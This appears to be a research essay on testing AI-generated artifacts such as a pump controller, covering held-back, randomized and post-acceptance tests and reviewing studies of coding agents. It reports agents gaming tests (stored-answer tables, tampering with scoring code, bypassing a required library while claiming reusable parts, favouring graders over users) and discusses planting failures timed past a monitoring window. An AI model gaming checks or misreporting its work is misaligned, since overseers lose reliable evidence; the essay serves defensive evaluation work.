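# Secret, randomized and post-acceptance testing of artifacts made by AI

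## Accepting an artifact on trial results alone

Acceptance testing means putting a product through trials and deciding from the results whether to use it. Engineers, drug regulators and software companies all depend on it, usually together with inspection, in which someone who understands the product reads the drawings or source code and can explain why it should work. AI systems now produce programs, chip designs, candidate drugs and plans that people cannot inspect in this way, because there is too much to read or because nobody can understand it. The people who receive these artifacts have to decide whether to use them based on little more than trial results.

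Software has gone furthest toward accepting artifacts on trial results alone. In *SpecBench*, a set of programming tasks for coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise code on their own), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe that these agents write more code than any developer can review, so oversight comes to depend on the automated test suite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large real case, in which Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days, adding about a million lines. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, merged the change into the main codebase once the existing test suite, with more than a million individual checks, passed on every platform. He also had other evidence, because separate copies of Claude had searched each change for faults and he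 had compared much of the new code with the old by eye. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. In one of them, a call ran in debug builds, which developers use to find faults, but was missing from the release builds that go out to users.

Claude had worked against that same test suite, fixing failures until every test passed. By Sumner's account the result is good, and knowing the tests did no visible harm. But the reviewers could compare the new code with the old, file by file. A program written from scratch has no earlier version to compare against, so a maker that knows the tests can fit the program to them and neglect whatever they don't cover.

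### The pump controller

Suppose a water utility asks an AI system to write the controller for its pumps. The program must start a pump on demand and bring it up to speed without a pressure surge that could burst a pipe, whatever the level in the tank, the pressure in the main and the time since the last start. The utility's engineers cannot follow the code well enough to vouch for it. They run 1,000 trial start-ups and, if all succeed, accept the controller and use it for 10,000 start-ups in service. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two numbers in a model of an AI coding assistant that a company tests and then releases.

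Suppose the controller fails independently with probability p at each start-up, and p is the same in trials as in service. It then passes all the trials with probability (1 − p)^1000. For p = 1%, that is about 1 in 23,000. For p = 0.1%, it is 37%, and a controller that passes will fail about 10 times in service. So a clean record leaves room for some failures, but it is strong evidence against a bad controller. At the usual 95% confidence, it rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3%, or 30 failures in service. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point with an example in which someone starts with even odds that a system is bad, and a bad system misbehaves 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the system is bad are below 1 in 20,000.

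All of this assumes that p is the same in trials and in service. A controller that never fails in trials but fails once in 100 start-ups afterwards is certain to pass 1,000 trials, or a million. Passing therefore leaves the even odds unchanged, and about 100 failures follow in service. Kovařík and colleagues reach the same result for an AI system that can tell tests from use and whose goals concern only what happens in use. Its good behaviour in tests shows what it is able to do, but gives no other information about how it will behave afterwards.

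### The generator and the artifact

In that model, the AI system itself is under test. The pump case involves a generator, which is the AI system that writes the controller and hands it over, and an artifact, which is the controller. Only the artifact goes through the trials.

The generator may know a lot, including how utilities usually test pumps and what a typical test rig looks like, but it acts before handover. Commitment is the moment after which it can no longer change the artifact. From then on, its knowledge and plans matter only to the extent that it has already built them into the artifact.

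The artifact may have none of the generator's intelligence. A drug molecule has no clock and no memory, so it can act differently in a trial and in use only where the physical conditions differ. The pump controller reads a few gauges and may or may not have a clock and a count of past starts. But an artifact needs very little to behave differently during a test. The diesel cars in the Volkswagen scandal carried software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode while it lasted. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a firmware update, with the change timed to take effect several months later. Kovařík and colleagues cite both as cases in which people undermined an evaluation. People had worked out beforehand what the car or printer would do, so it needed only a trigger, a condition on which its behaviour would change.

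Some artifacts keep more of the generator's abilities. An AI system trained by another AI system, for example, can reason about its own situation during the trial. Much of the research on strategic behaviour under test concerns AI models that can do this, so its results should be applied with care to a pump controller, which cannot work out anything new after commitment.

### When known tests do no harm

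The utility's requirement is a safe start in every situation that will arise in service. Call the set of those situations R, and the set that the trials cover T. Passing shows that the controller behaves correctly on T, and the utility has to infer how it behaves on the rest of R. As in an opinion poll, a sample can represent the whole population if nobody chose or prepared it with the answer in mind. Once the generator knows T and fits the controller to it, passing is evidence only of how the controller behaves on T.

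The utility could publish every test in advance without making them less reliable only if T covers all of R. An artifact that fits the tests then meets the whole requirement. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and stores nothing has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can run every pair and doesn't need to know how the designer arrived at the circuit. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs, too many for any tester to run. Memory makes full coverage even harder, because the pump controller's response may depend on all the starts before, so each situation to test is an entire history. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a finite suite, including their own, cannot certify that a program meets its whole specification. Formal proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, but it is a different method from testing, and somebody must first write the requirement down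 exactly.

The gap also concerns what the testers measure. If they record only whether the pump reached its speed, a controller that sends a damaging surge down the pipe each time will pass in every situation they try. Kovařík and colleagues model this by giving a misaligned AI system the extra option of a harmful act that the evaluator can't distinguish from compliance. In their model, such a system never has reason to behave well. Keeping the tests secret doesn't help when the testers' measurements miss the harm.

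### How an artifact comes to fit its tests

A tuned artifact fits the trials its maker expects rather than the requirement. A search procedure that produces many candidates, scores them on the tests and keeps the best will produce tuned artifacts even if nobody intends it, because a candidate that fits only the tests scores as well as one that does the job and is often easier to find. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the task was to produce a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests, but it instead kept a table of stored answers to the test programs, which passed 97%.

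An older case involves no language model. The computer scientist Charles Ofria kept a population of small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the inputs in the test environment never changed and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes the story from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes. Deleting the mutants that copied faster in the test was enough to produce this behavior, even though the programs had no aims and no idea of a test. In the same way, if the utility's rig always has its tank half full and the generator tries out variants on that rig, the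 variant that survives may handle a full tank badly.

Deliberate gaming requires a generator that can distinguish passing the tests from doing what the user wants, and that aims to pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documents this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the code that scored its work, and when METR asked it whether one such plan kept to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit gaming by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds many cases from 2026 that look premeditated. Such a generator aims only for a high score, so the artifact's failure in use is a by-product and often a crude one. METR noted that the programs usually broke in ways that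 were easy to spot.

Accident and intent are hard to tell apart in practice. Zhao and colleagues class the table of stored answers as a deliberate exploit by the agent that wrote it, although the search process selected it over the real compiler. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, Claude at one stage replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which could be gaming or a literal reading of the request. NIST, the US standards agency, holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the result violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. That seems right for the utility's decision too, since a burst pipe costs the same either way. The model's intent matters more for the choice of defense, because it affects where the failure is and how soon it will appear.

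A generator might also aim for the artifact to fail in service. The argument goes back to a 2014 passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Muehlhauser quotes. An AI system with aims that its makers would reject does best to behave well while they are watching and can stop it. A system with good aims also does best to behave well, so good behaviour in a sandbox does not distinguish the two. The argument applies to an artifact only if the generator has such an aim and can predict fairly well how people will decide whether to accept the artifact. Such a generator would hand over a controller that passes its trials on the rig, because failing there would get the controller rejected and draw suspicion to the generator, whereas failing in service would do the damage the generator intended.

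The disputed premise is that a generator has such aims. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on Bostrom's scenario, *Treacherous Turn*, calls it a "hypothetical event", but Muehlhauser says it has already happened in Ofria's programs. Those programs did behave well under test and badly elsewhere, but selection produced that behaviour, so they are no evidence that a generator would plan a failure. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) states that current models "do not appear to sabotage on their own", though some have shown signs of covert underperformance; in the study, a human expert played the misaligned model. The closest thing to contrary evidence is an Anthropic finding, reported by Rogero, that models that learned to game tests in training also became much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research. Coding agents have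 thus been observed gaming tests deliberately, but the idea that a generator would plant a later failure remains a possibility that people argue for. The aim could also come from a person. Kovařík and colleagues list poisoned training data and cyber attacks among the ways a coding assistant might come to write vulnerable code.

### What each defense hides

Five defenses try to keep the maker's knowledge from deciding the outcome, and each withholds a different fact.

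In a held-back test, the content is kept from the generator until handover. The utility describes the requirement in full and gives the generator 200 of the trial start-ups to practise on, but shows it none of the other 800.

In a randomized test, the utility may publish the whole range of tank levels and pressures from which it will choose. It picks 1,000 combinations at random only after the controller is final, so there is no list to leak before then.

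In an unannounced trial, the date is secret, though the content may be public. For example, engineers arrive at a pumping station without warning and run the trial on the controller as they find it.

Canary deployment is named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. The utility lets the new controller run 5 of its 200 pumps, supplying water to real customers, before extending it to the other 195. This conceals the difference between trial and use by removing most of it.

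After accepting the artifact, the engineers keep recording the pressure at every start-up in service and do not disclose when they will stop. The monitoring window is the period in which they would notice a failure and act on it. To make the artifact fail unnoticed, a generator would have to guess when the window ends.

These facts need to be hidden from different parties. The generator must not learn the content of a test or the outcome of a draw before commitment. A leak the day after cannot help a controller that nobody can alter and that has no outside connection. The artifact must not be able to distinguish trial from use while it runs. Dates and the length of the window matter both before commitment and during the run, because a generator that predicts them can write them into the code, but only a controller with a clock or a counter can act on them.

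Held-back and randomized tests are meant to catch an artifact that fits a known list of trials, whether search or gaming produced it. A generator that is trying to cause a later failure may not need the list. It can write a controller that starts the pump correctly under every combination of level and pressure but fails at the 5,000th start. No choice of 1,000 start-ups on a new controller will reach that failure.

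## Held-back tests and what they catch

A utility that gives the AI generating its controller 200 trial start-ups and holds back another 800 gets a pass rate for each set. A controller that meets the requirement should do about equally well on both, while one that merely fits the 200 will do worse on the 800. Zhao and colleagues measure how far coding agents have gamed their tests by the gap Δ = s_v − s_h, where s_v is the share of visible tests that an artifact passes and s_h is the share of held-back tests it passes. The method comes from automated program repair, in which a search edits faulty code until its tests pass. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran the repaired programs on tests that the search had not seen.

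The gap alone is not enough to justify accepting a controller, because a controller that fails every test has a gap of zero. When Zhao and colleagues had agents write a C compiler, the gaps ranged from 0 points for compilers that did not work to 99 for tables of stored answers, with a median of 55. The utility should base its decision on s_h, which estimates how the controller does in situations that the generator did not practise on. The gap shows how far the visible pass rate would have misled the engineers.

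### More tests of the same kind

The easiest way to hold tests back is to write one suite and remove part of it at random. *EvilGenie* did this with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. It tested three commercial agents: Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. The agents could read, run and edit the rest.

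Nine of the problems had defective tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the held-back tests, as expected, since a stored answer doesn't help with an input the agent never saw. But three of Claude Code's programs passed every visible and held-back test without solving the problem, using shortcuts that happened to work on the inputs in the suite. A typical shortcut of this sort solves small cases by brute force and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones.

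Luck could explain some escapes like these. If a shortcut is wrong on 5% of the inputs that the suite samples, it passes ten held-back tests with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Holding back 100 tests would bring that below 1%. But *EvilGenie* attributes the three escapes to a poor distribution of test cases, which more tests of the same kind would not fix. If the suite's writers left out the inputs on which the shortcut fails, any random subset of the suite will lack them too.

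The researchers also had language models read each program and judge whether it was an honest solution, and this worked better than the held-back tests. On the problems whose tests were sound, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The comparison is based on only 12 known cases of gaming. Human reviewers looked mainly at programs that some method had flagged, so a program that fooled every method would probably not have been counted.

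The programs were also short, and model judges have to inspect the code, which gets harder as the code grows. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave model judges the records of agents that had cheated on their tests. The judges caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65% on changes to larger software projects. The advantage of judges over held-back tests may therefore disappear for an artifact that nobody can read.

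### Tests that combine features

Zhao and colleagues split their tests by kind instead of at random. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The 1,779 visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the 2,783 held-back tests check combinations of features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-back test does both in one query. The agents can read in the specification that users will combine the features. A reference program for each task passes both suites, so it is possible to pass all the held-back tests.

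In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-back tests than on the visible ones, depending on which of three search strategies was used to choose among its drafts.

Held-back tests worked best against a 2,900-line table of stored answers that one search had selected over a genuine C compiler. The agent had filled the table by running the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler, and saving the outputs. The table passed none of the 299 held-back tests and the genuine compiler passed 43%, so anyone choosing by the held-back score would have kept the compiler.

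Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Holding back a random subset of the single-feature tests instead would have caught the stored answers but missed this fault, because none of those tests used two features together.

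The gap also grows with program size. Zhao and colleagues report that it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code in their abstract, but by 27 in the body of the paper. The figure in the body is for the 90th percentile of the gap, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Still, the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

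They attribute this to the number of possible feature interactions growing faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. The held-back suites did not keep up either, averaging 102 tests on the smallest tasks and 99 on the largest, where the reference programs are about nine times as long. So even when a large program scores well on the held-back tests, more of its feature combinations remain untested than in a small program.

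The same paper includes earlier experiments in which agents tried to improve existing code. On ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing, the held-back score covered more instances of the same problem, and 46.8% of attempts improved the visible score without improving the held-back one. On 43 tasks of speeding up small programs for graphics chips, that share was 73.8%. For these tasks, the visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the held-back score was the speed of a whole training run that used it. The share was larger where the held-back measure was less like the visible one, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. On the graphics-chip tasks, the gap between visible and held-back success also grew as the agents kept optimising, from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

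### How far the tests should differ

These results differ because some held-back tests resemble the visible tests more closely than others. In general, the less similar they are, the more tuned artifacts the held-back tests catch. Stored answers to the visible tests fail on almost any new input, so even a random split exposes them. A shortcut that works on common inputs fails only when a test uses uncommon ones. Features that work separately but not together fail only when a test combines them.

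Held-back tests may also need to measure something different from the visible tests. *EvilGenie* includes an anecdote about GenProg, an early program-repair tool that had to repair a program for sorting lists. The checker only verified that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. Testing on any number of held-back lists would not have exposed this if the testers had used the same checker.

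A much larger case is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision. During development, its developers tested it against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 programs, and the compiler passes all of them. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on their own compiler tests, where it passed 97.8% of the visible set and 83.3% of the held-back set. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs. For instance, the compiler accepted a call that passed three arguments to a two-parameter function. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so nothing in the development process had required the compiler to reject anything.

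The 83.3% pass rate makes the compiler look better than it is, because 150 of the 299 held-back tests came from the torture suite, which its developers had used all along. If the compiler passed all of those, as its record suggests, then its 50 or so failures were among the other 149 tests, a failure rate of about one in three. An overall pass rate on held-back tests depends heavily on the mix of tests, so testers should report a separate rate for each kind.

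A test can also demand something outside the requirement. Such a test fails honestly built artifacts along with tuned ones, and if the generator can see it, the generator may be able to pass only by gaming it. On the nine *EvilGenie* problems with defective tests, Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. On the sound problems, none of the three did so more than about 2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues guard against defective tests by checking that a reference program passes every test, but a utility that orders a new kind of controller may have no such program.

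For the pump controller, 800 held-back start-ups add little if they all come from the rig on which the generator practised, with the tank half full. The engineers would learn more from a few dozen start-ups that combine conditions the visible trials vary one at a time, such as a full tank, low pressure in the main and a restart seconds after a stop. They should also record the pressure surge as well as the pump's speed.

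### Withholding tests while the generator works

Held-back tests can also change the artifact itself, because the generator has fewer tests to target while it works. Zhong and colleagues measured this by taking problems from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and altering the tests to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any pass counts as cheating. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected value was wrong.

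The researchers then compared three levels of access to the tests in the SWE-bench tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to near zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered problems. Read-only access restored performance on those problems and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and treated it as a special case.

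The near-zero figure is partly a result of the experiment's design. The altered tests accept only answers that contradict the specification, so an agent that cannot see the tests has almost no way to work out which answers will pass. Most of the few attempts that still passed seem to have been programs general enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests thus stopped agents from fitting arbitrary details, but the experiment provides little evidence about a generator that correctly guesses what an ordinary, sensible test will check. Honest performance probably dropped because programmers also use tests to learn what the customer wants.

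In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared what an agent delivers with and without test results to work from. They asked GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, to rebuild a web data table in another programming framework. The agent had to deliver it as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. The original table served as the specification, and the researchers had 222 tests of its behaviour. The tests operate a web page, so they can reach the library only through a demonstration page that uses it.

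In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them without limit and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Six of these runs included an instruction to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. The researchers then audited four functions of the table (selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around by keyboard) to see whether the demonstration page really used the library for them. The results table covers three runs in each condition.

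| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Functions bypassing the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Functions bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Names and results, with the instruction | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Names and results, without it | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

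In the run that scored 161, the agent never ran the tests. The other eleven runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them at least one function bypassed the library. The agent had either written a second copy of the function into the demonstration page or written it only there. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's closing message described reusable parts.

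The researchers confirmed the audit by disabling library functions and rerunning the tests. In all twelve cases where a library function existed but the page did not use it, the score stayed the same. In a run where the page did use the library, disabling the resizing function made 12 of 29 tests fail.

The agent failed to build a reusable library, which the task required but none of the 222 tests measured. The tests themselves were sound, and the agent did not tamper with them. The audit served as a very distant held-back test. It was fair because the task description asked for reusable parts and ruled out a one-piece demonstration. Withholding the test code achieved little here, since the agent could reach a near-perfect score using the test names and repeated results.

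The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence than they look. The agent delivered no demonstration page in those six runs, so Ma and colleagues wrote the pages and connected them to the library. Their code also affected the scores, as correcting one of these pages lowered a score from 170 to 148. The top row does show that the agent built working but incomplete libraries when it had no tests to run, with 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours missing. The experiment covers one task and one coding agent with two models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

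### Tuning or incompetence

A gap between visible and held-back scores may show only that the generator is weak. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, as ranked by a test of general knowledge. If the gap measured skill at gaming tests, we would expect larger gaps in stronger models. They define any positive gap as gaming, but they also say that the database with separately built features was not a deliberate exploit, and that some combinations of features may be hard to program.

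Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* against assuming that a program is gaming the tests because it passes the visible ones and fails hidden ones. In one example, a program had to add up the time covered by a series of intervals. It handled overlapping intervals wrongly but passed all three visible tests because none contained an overlap. In another, a function that should have worked on any list of numbers returned 6 for one visible list, 14 for the other and 0 for everything else. Both programs fail hidden tests, but only the second is gaming. In *EvilGenie*, four of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests and failed a held-back one were honest attempts. Three of these were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

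The utility can reject a controller without knowing why it failed, but the cause affects what the engineers do next. If the generator lacks the ability, they need a better generator. If it has the ability but tailored the controller to the visible trials, they could change what they show it.

The pattern of failures gives some indication of whether code is cheating or has an honest mistake. The honest attempts in *EvilGenie* each failed a single held-back test, whereas the table of stored answers failed all 299. If the code is short enough, someone can also read the part that failed. Khalifa and colleagues used a small language model for this. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 to 0.81).

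The engineers could also show the generator some of the harder tests and see whether the gap closes. When Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could combine the features once they had a reason to. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The database result needs some caution because that task has only 11 held-back tests, each worth 9 points. A gap can also shrink because the visible score falls, even if the held-back score doesn't improve.

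Tuning and incompetence can occur together. A weak generator that patches its program until each visible test passes, without building the underlying structure, has tuned the program unintentionally. The visible scores give this reading some support, because they were nearly the same for weak and strong models, and a model that was only worse at programming should have scored lower on those tests too. But the visible tests were also easier, since each tried a single feature, and that would produce a gap between visible and held-back scores even without tuning.

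A control would separate the two effects. The utility could have the same generator write a second controller from the description alone and run it on both sets of trials. Suppose this controller passes 80% of the visible trials and 60% of the held-back ones, while the controller written with the visible trials passes 100% and 65%. The gaps are 20 and 35 points. Of the 35 points, 20 reflect the harder held-back trials and 15 come from practising on the visible ones. The controller with the larger gap is still better, because it passes more of the held-back trials.

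## How the generator learns or guesses hidden tests

Holding back 800 start-ups helps the utility only while the generator doesn't know what they are. The generator can infer some of them from the description of the controller and from how engineers usually test pumps. If it may submit several versions, it can learn something about the start-ups from the results of earlier versions. It can also try to access the file where the engineers keep them. These routes are inference, feedback and extraction, and a precaution against one often doesn't protect against the others.

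### Predicting what testers will check

A model trained on published code has also learned from published tests, and testers sometimes draw on those when they write hidden suites. *SpecBench*, for example, drew on GCC's torture suite for its held-back compiler tests. Testers also habitually try zero, the largest permitted value and the empty list, and anyone testing a pump controller will probably try a full tank.

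Researchers have mostly measured models' ability to anticipate hidden tests indirectly, by asking the models to write tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave six coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source programs and asked for a full test suite for each. The benchmark also includes an average of 74 faulty copies of each program, each of which breaks a single requirement. The reference suite catches every faulty copy, and 73% of the copies fail exactly one reference test. An agent whose suite catches one of these copies has, in effect, thought of the same check as a particular hidden test. Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of all the faulty copies, GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four agents caught fewer than 40%. In a typical miss, the specification required a command to accept several file paths, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that tried only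 one.

So the best agents can perhaps foresee half of a thorough suite. This estimate may be too low for a generator that tries to guess the tests, since these agents were only trying to write good ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 31.3% to 46.5% when it reasoned for longer. The estimate may also be too high, because Egashira and colleagues derived the specifications from the reference tests, so the text described every tested behaviour. When the same agents wrote programs from these specifications, the programs passed 65 to 93% of the reference tests, so the agents evidently passed many tests they would not have thought of, just by following the specification.

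Other results suggest that prediction is harder when nobody has polished the specification in this way. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and the correct human implementation passed only 30 to 56% of the suites. One wrong expectation fails a whole suite, so the share of individual tests that were wrong could be much smaller. *FeatureArc* (2026) compares runs in which agents added the same feature to a program. The agents' own final tests barely predicted the hidden test results, since code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% of the time when they failed. In 18% of the stages that failed, the hidden suite did not compile against the agent's code, most often because names or types did not match.

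Results from programming contests are more favourable. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used 41 problems from the contest site Codeforces, all newer than the model's stated training cutoff. Test suites written by an agent exposed more faulty programs than those from any other method the researchers reproduced. But Codeforces publishes only sample tests for these problems, so the comparison can't show how closely the agent's suites resembled the hidden tests.

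When the grader is a language model, the generator has to predict that model's judgement. Most of the models in *RPRA* (2026) predicted a model judge's verdicts better than chance on most datasets, and they still did so, though less accurately, when the researchers reversed the scoring rubric. This may require little knowledge of the judge, because a model that can tell which questions are hard for it can roughly predict where it will lose marks.

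Some agents decide what to submit by reasoning about hidden tests or how grading works. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) calls this "evaluator-aware patching" and found it in 8.78% of the runs it reviewed, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo model repaired faults in open-source software. For example, one agent hesitated to restore a test file because the grader might have installed its own version. Of the evaluator-aware runs, 56.39% passed the tests, compared with 59.99% of all runs.

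Guessing about the grader thus brought no visible advantage. The comparison doesn't show that guessing was useless, because agents may start to think about the grader when they are stuck, in runs that would have gone badly anyway. The category is also broad, since an agent can reason about how grading works without predicting any tests. Fetching an existing solution from elsewhere seems to have helped much more. Agents did this in 4.32% of runs, and 72.34% of those runs passed.

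A guess about the hidden tests matters only if the model acts on it. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 beliefs about what its users wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

### When a correct guess does harm

If the generator guesses that the engineers will test the controller by restarting the pump seconds after a stop, and writes a controller that can handle this, the guess has made the controller better. A correct guess does harm only when the tests don't cover the whole requirement, because otherwise any controller that passes them is correct.

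The pump trials don't cover every case, since the engineers want to use 800 successes to predict thousands of start-ups that nobody tried. How much a guess about the trials matters therefore depends on how exact it is. If the generator knew that one trial would have the tank 62% full, a certain pressure in the main and nine seconds since the last start, it could store a response that works for that case but fails when the tank is 63% full. An exact guess is difficult, though. If each of the three quantities has 100 distinguishable levels, there are a million combinations, and the engineers use 800. It is much easier to guess that they will try nearly full tanks, and the natural way to prepare for that is to write code that handles nearly full tanks.

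Guesses about what the testers leave out are more dangerous, because they can be easy to make and useful to the generator. If the utility always runs its trials in summer, the generator can neglect cold starts without knowing any of the trials. A generator that wanted the controller to fail could put the fault there. In *Building to the Test*, the agents neglected the reusable library, which no test measured. A utility worried that the generator will guess its tests should therefore spend less effort disguising its existing trials and more finding the situations its engineers habitually skip.

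### What a pass/fail answer gives away

Feedback is easier to quantify than inference, because the testers decide how much of it to give. Suppose the engineers draw n held-back start-ups independently at random from the situations that occur in service. Let q be the share of all such situations that a controller handles correctly, and s the share of the n trials that it passes. If the generator settles on the controller without any information about the trials, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance that s is wrong by ε or more:

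P(|s − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Now let the generator receive k pass/fail answers before it hands over a final version. Each answer has two possible values, so there are at most 2^k sequences of answers. If we treat the generator's own random choices as fixed beforehand, each sequence leads to one final controller. The generator can therefore end up with at most 2^k different controllers, and the list of them does not depend on which trials the engineers drew. The chance that any controller on the list has a misleading score is at most the sum of the separate chances:

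P(some controller's score is wrong by ε or more) ≤ 2^k × 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk that the engineers are willing to run, and solving for ε gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general form of the counting step, in which the number of possible answers multiplies the chance of being misled.

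With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.04 before the generator receives any answers, 0.07 after 10 answers and 0.19 after 100. After 100 answers, a controller that scores 95% might handle only 76% of real situations correctly. The engineers would need about 20,000 trials to bring ε back down to 0.04.

The k in the formula counts bits, and a submission can reveal more than one. If the engineers report how many of the 1,000 trials a version passed, there are 1,001 possible reports, so each reveals up to about 10 bits. Ten such reports can weaken the bound about as much as 100 pass/fail answers. If the engineers list which trials failed, one submission can reveal 1,000 bits and ε rises to 0.59, making the guarantee nearly useless. Informal remarks also reveal information. If an engineer mentions that the last version caused a surge when the tank was full, the generator learns more than it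 would from "fail" alone.

The bound describes the worst case, and an ordinary generator may exploit the answers far less efficiently. Suppose it writes 100 controllers in advance, each with a true pass rate of 80% and failing independently of the others, and the engineers keep the one that scores best on the 1,000 trials. That controller will score about 83% by luck, 3 points above its true rate. Choosing one controller from 100 conveys fewer than 7 bits, for which the bound allows an error of 6 points.

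The formula also requires the trials to be drawn at random. If engineers choose them by judgement, they can still count the bits of feedback, but the result guarantees nothing about how the artifact will perform in service. The formula covers only what the generator learns from feedback, so a generator that already had the list of trials could score 100% with k = 0.

### Reusing held-back tests

Trials on a real pump take time and water, so the utility will want to reuse them. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout for data analysts. An analyst can do anything with the visible data but can consult the held-back data only through a program that limits what it reveals.

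Their main version, Thresholdout, compares the two scores. If they are close, it only confirms this, so the analyst learns little beyond the visible score they already knew. If they differ, it returns a score with calibrated random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it hides the influence of any single held-back case. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n².

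A second variant, SparseValidate, relies on counting the possible records of the exchange. Suppose the engineers check 100 versions, answer only "as expected" or "worse than expected", and stop after the third "worse than expected". Because at most three answers can be "worse than expected", there are at most 166,751 possible records. A record then takes about 17 bits instead of 100, which lowers ε from 0.19 to 0.09 for 1,000 trials.

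Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the held-back cases are independent draws from the distribution that matters and that nobody gets around the program. The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer studies the failed trials and then advises the generator. Thresholdout also saves information only when the visible and held-back scores usually agree, but the utility's most useful held-back trials are unlike the visible ones. Even an honest controller may score much lower on them, and almost every check will then use up some of the allowance. The utility could make some of the harder trials visible to bring the scores together, but that would show the generator what the utility wanted to hold back.

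There is a limit to how much better algorithms can help. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and chooses each question based on earlier answers. A generator that knows a lot about how pumps behave in service is close to being such an adversary.

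### Agents that went after the tests

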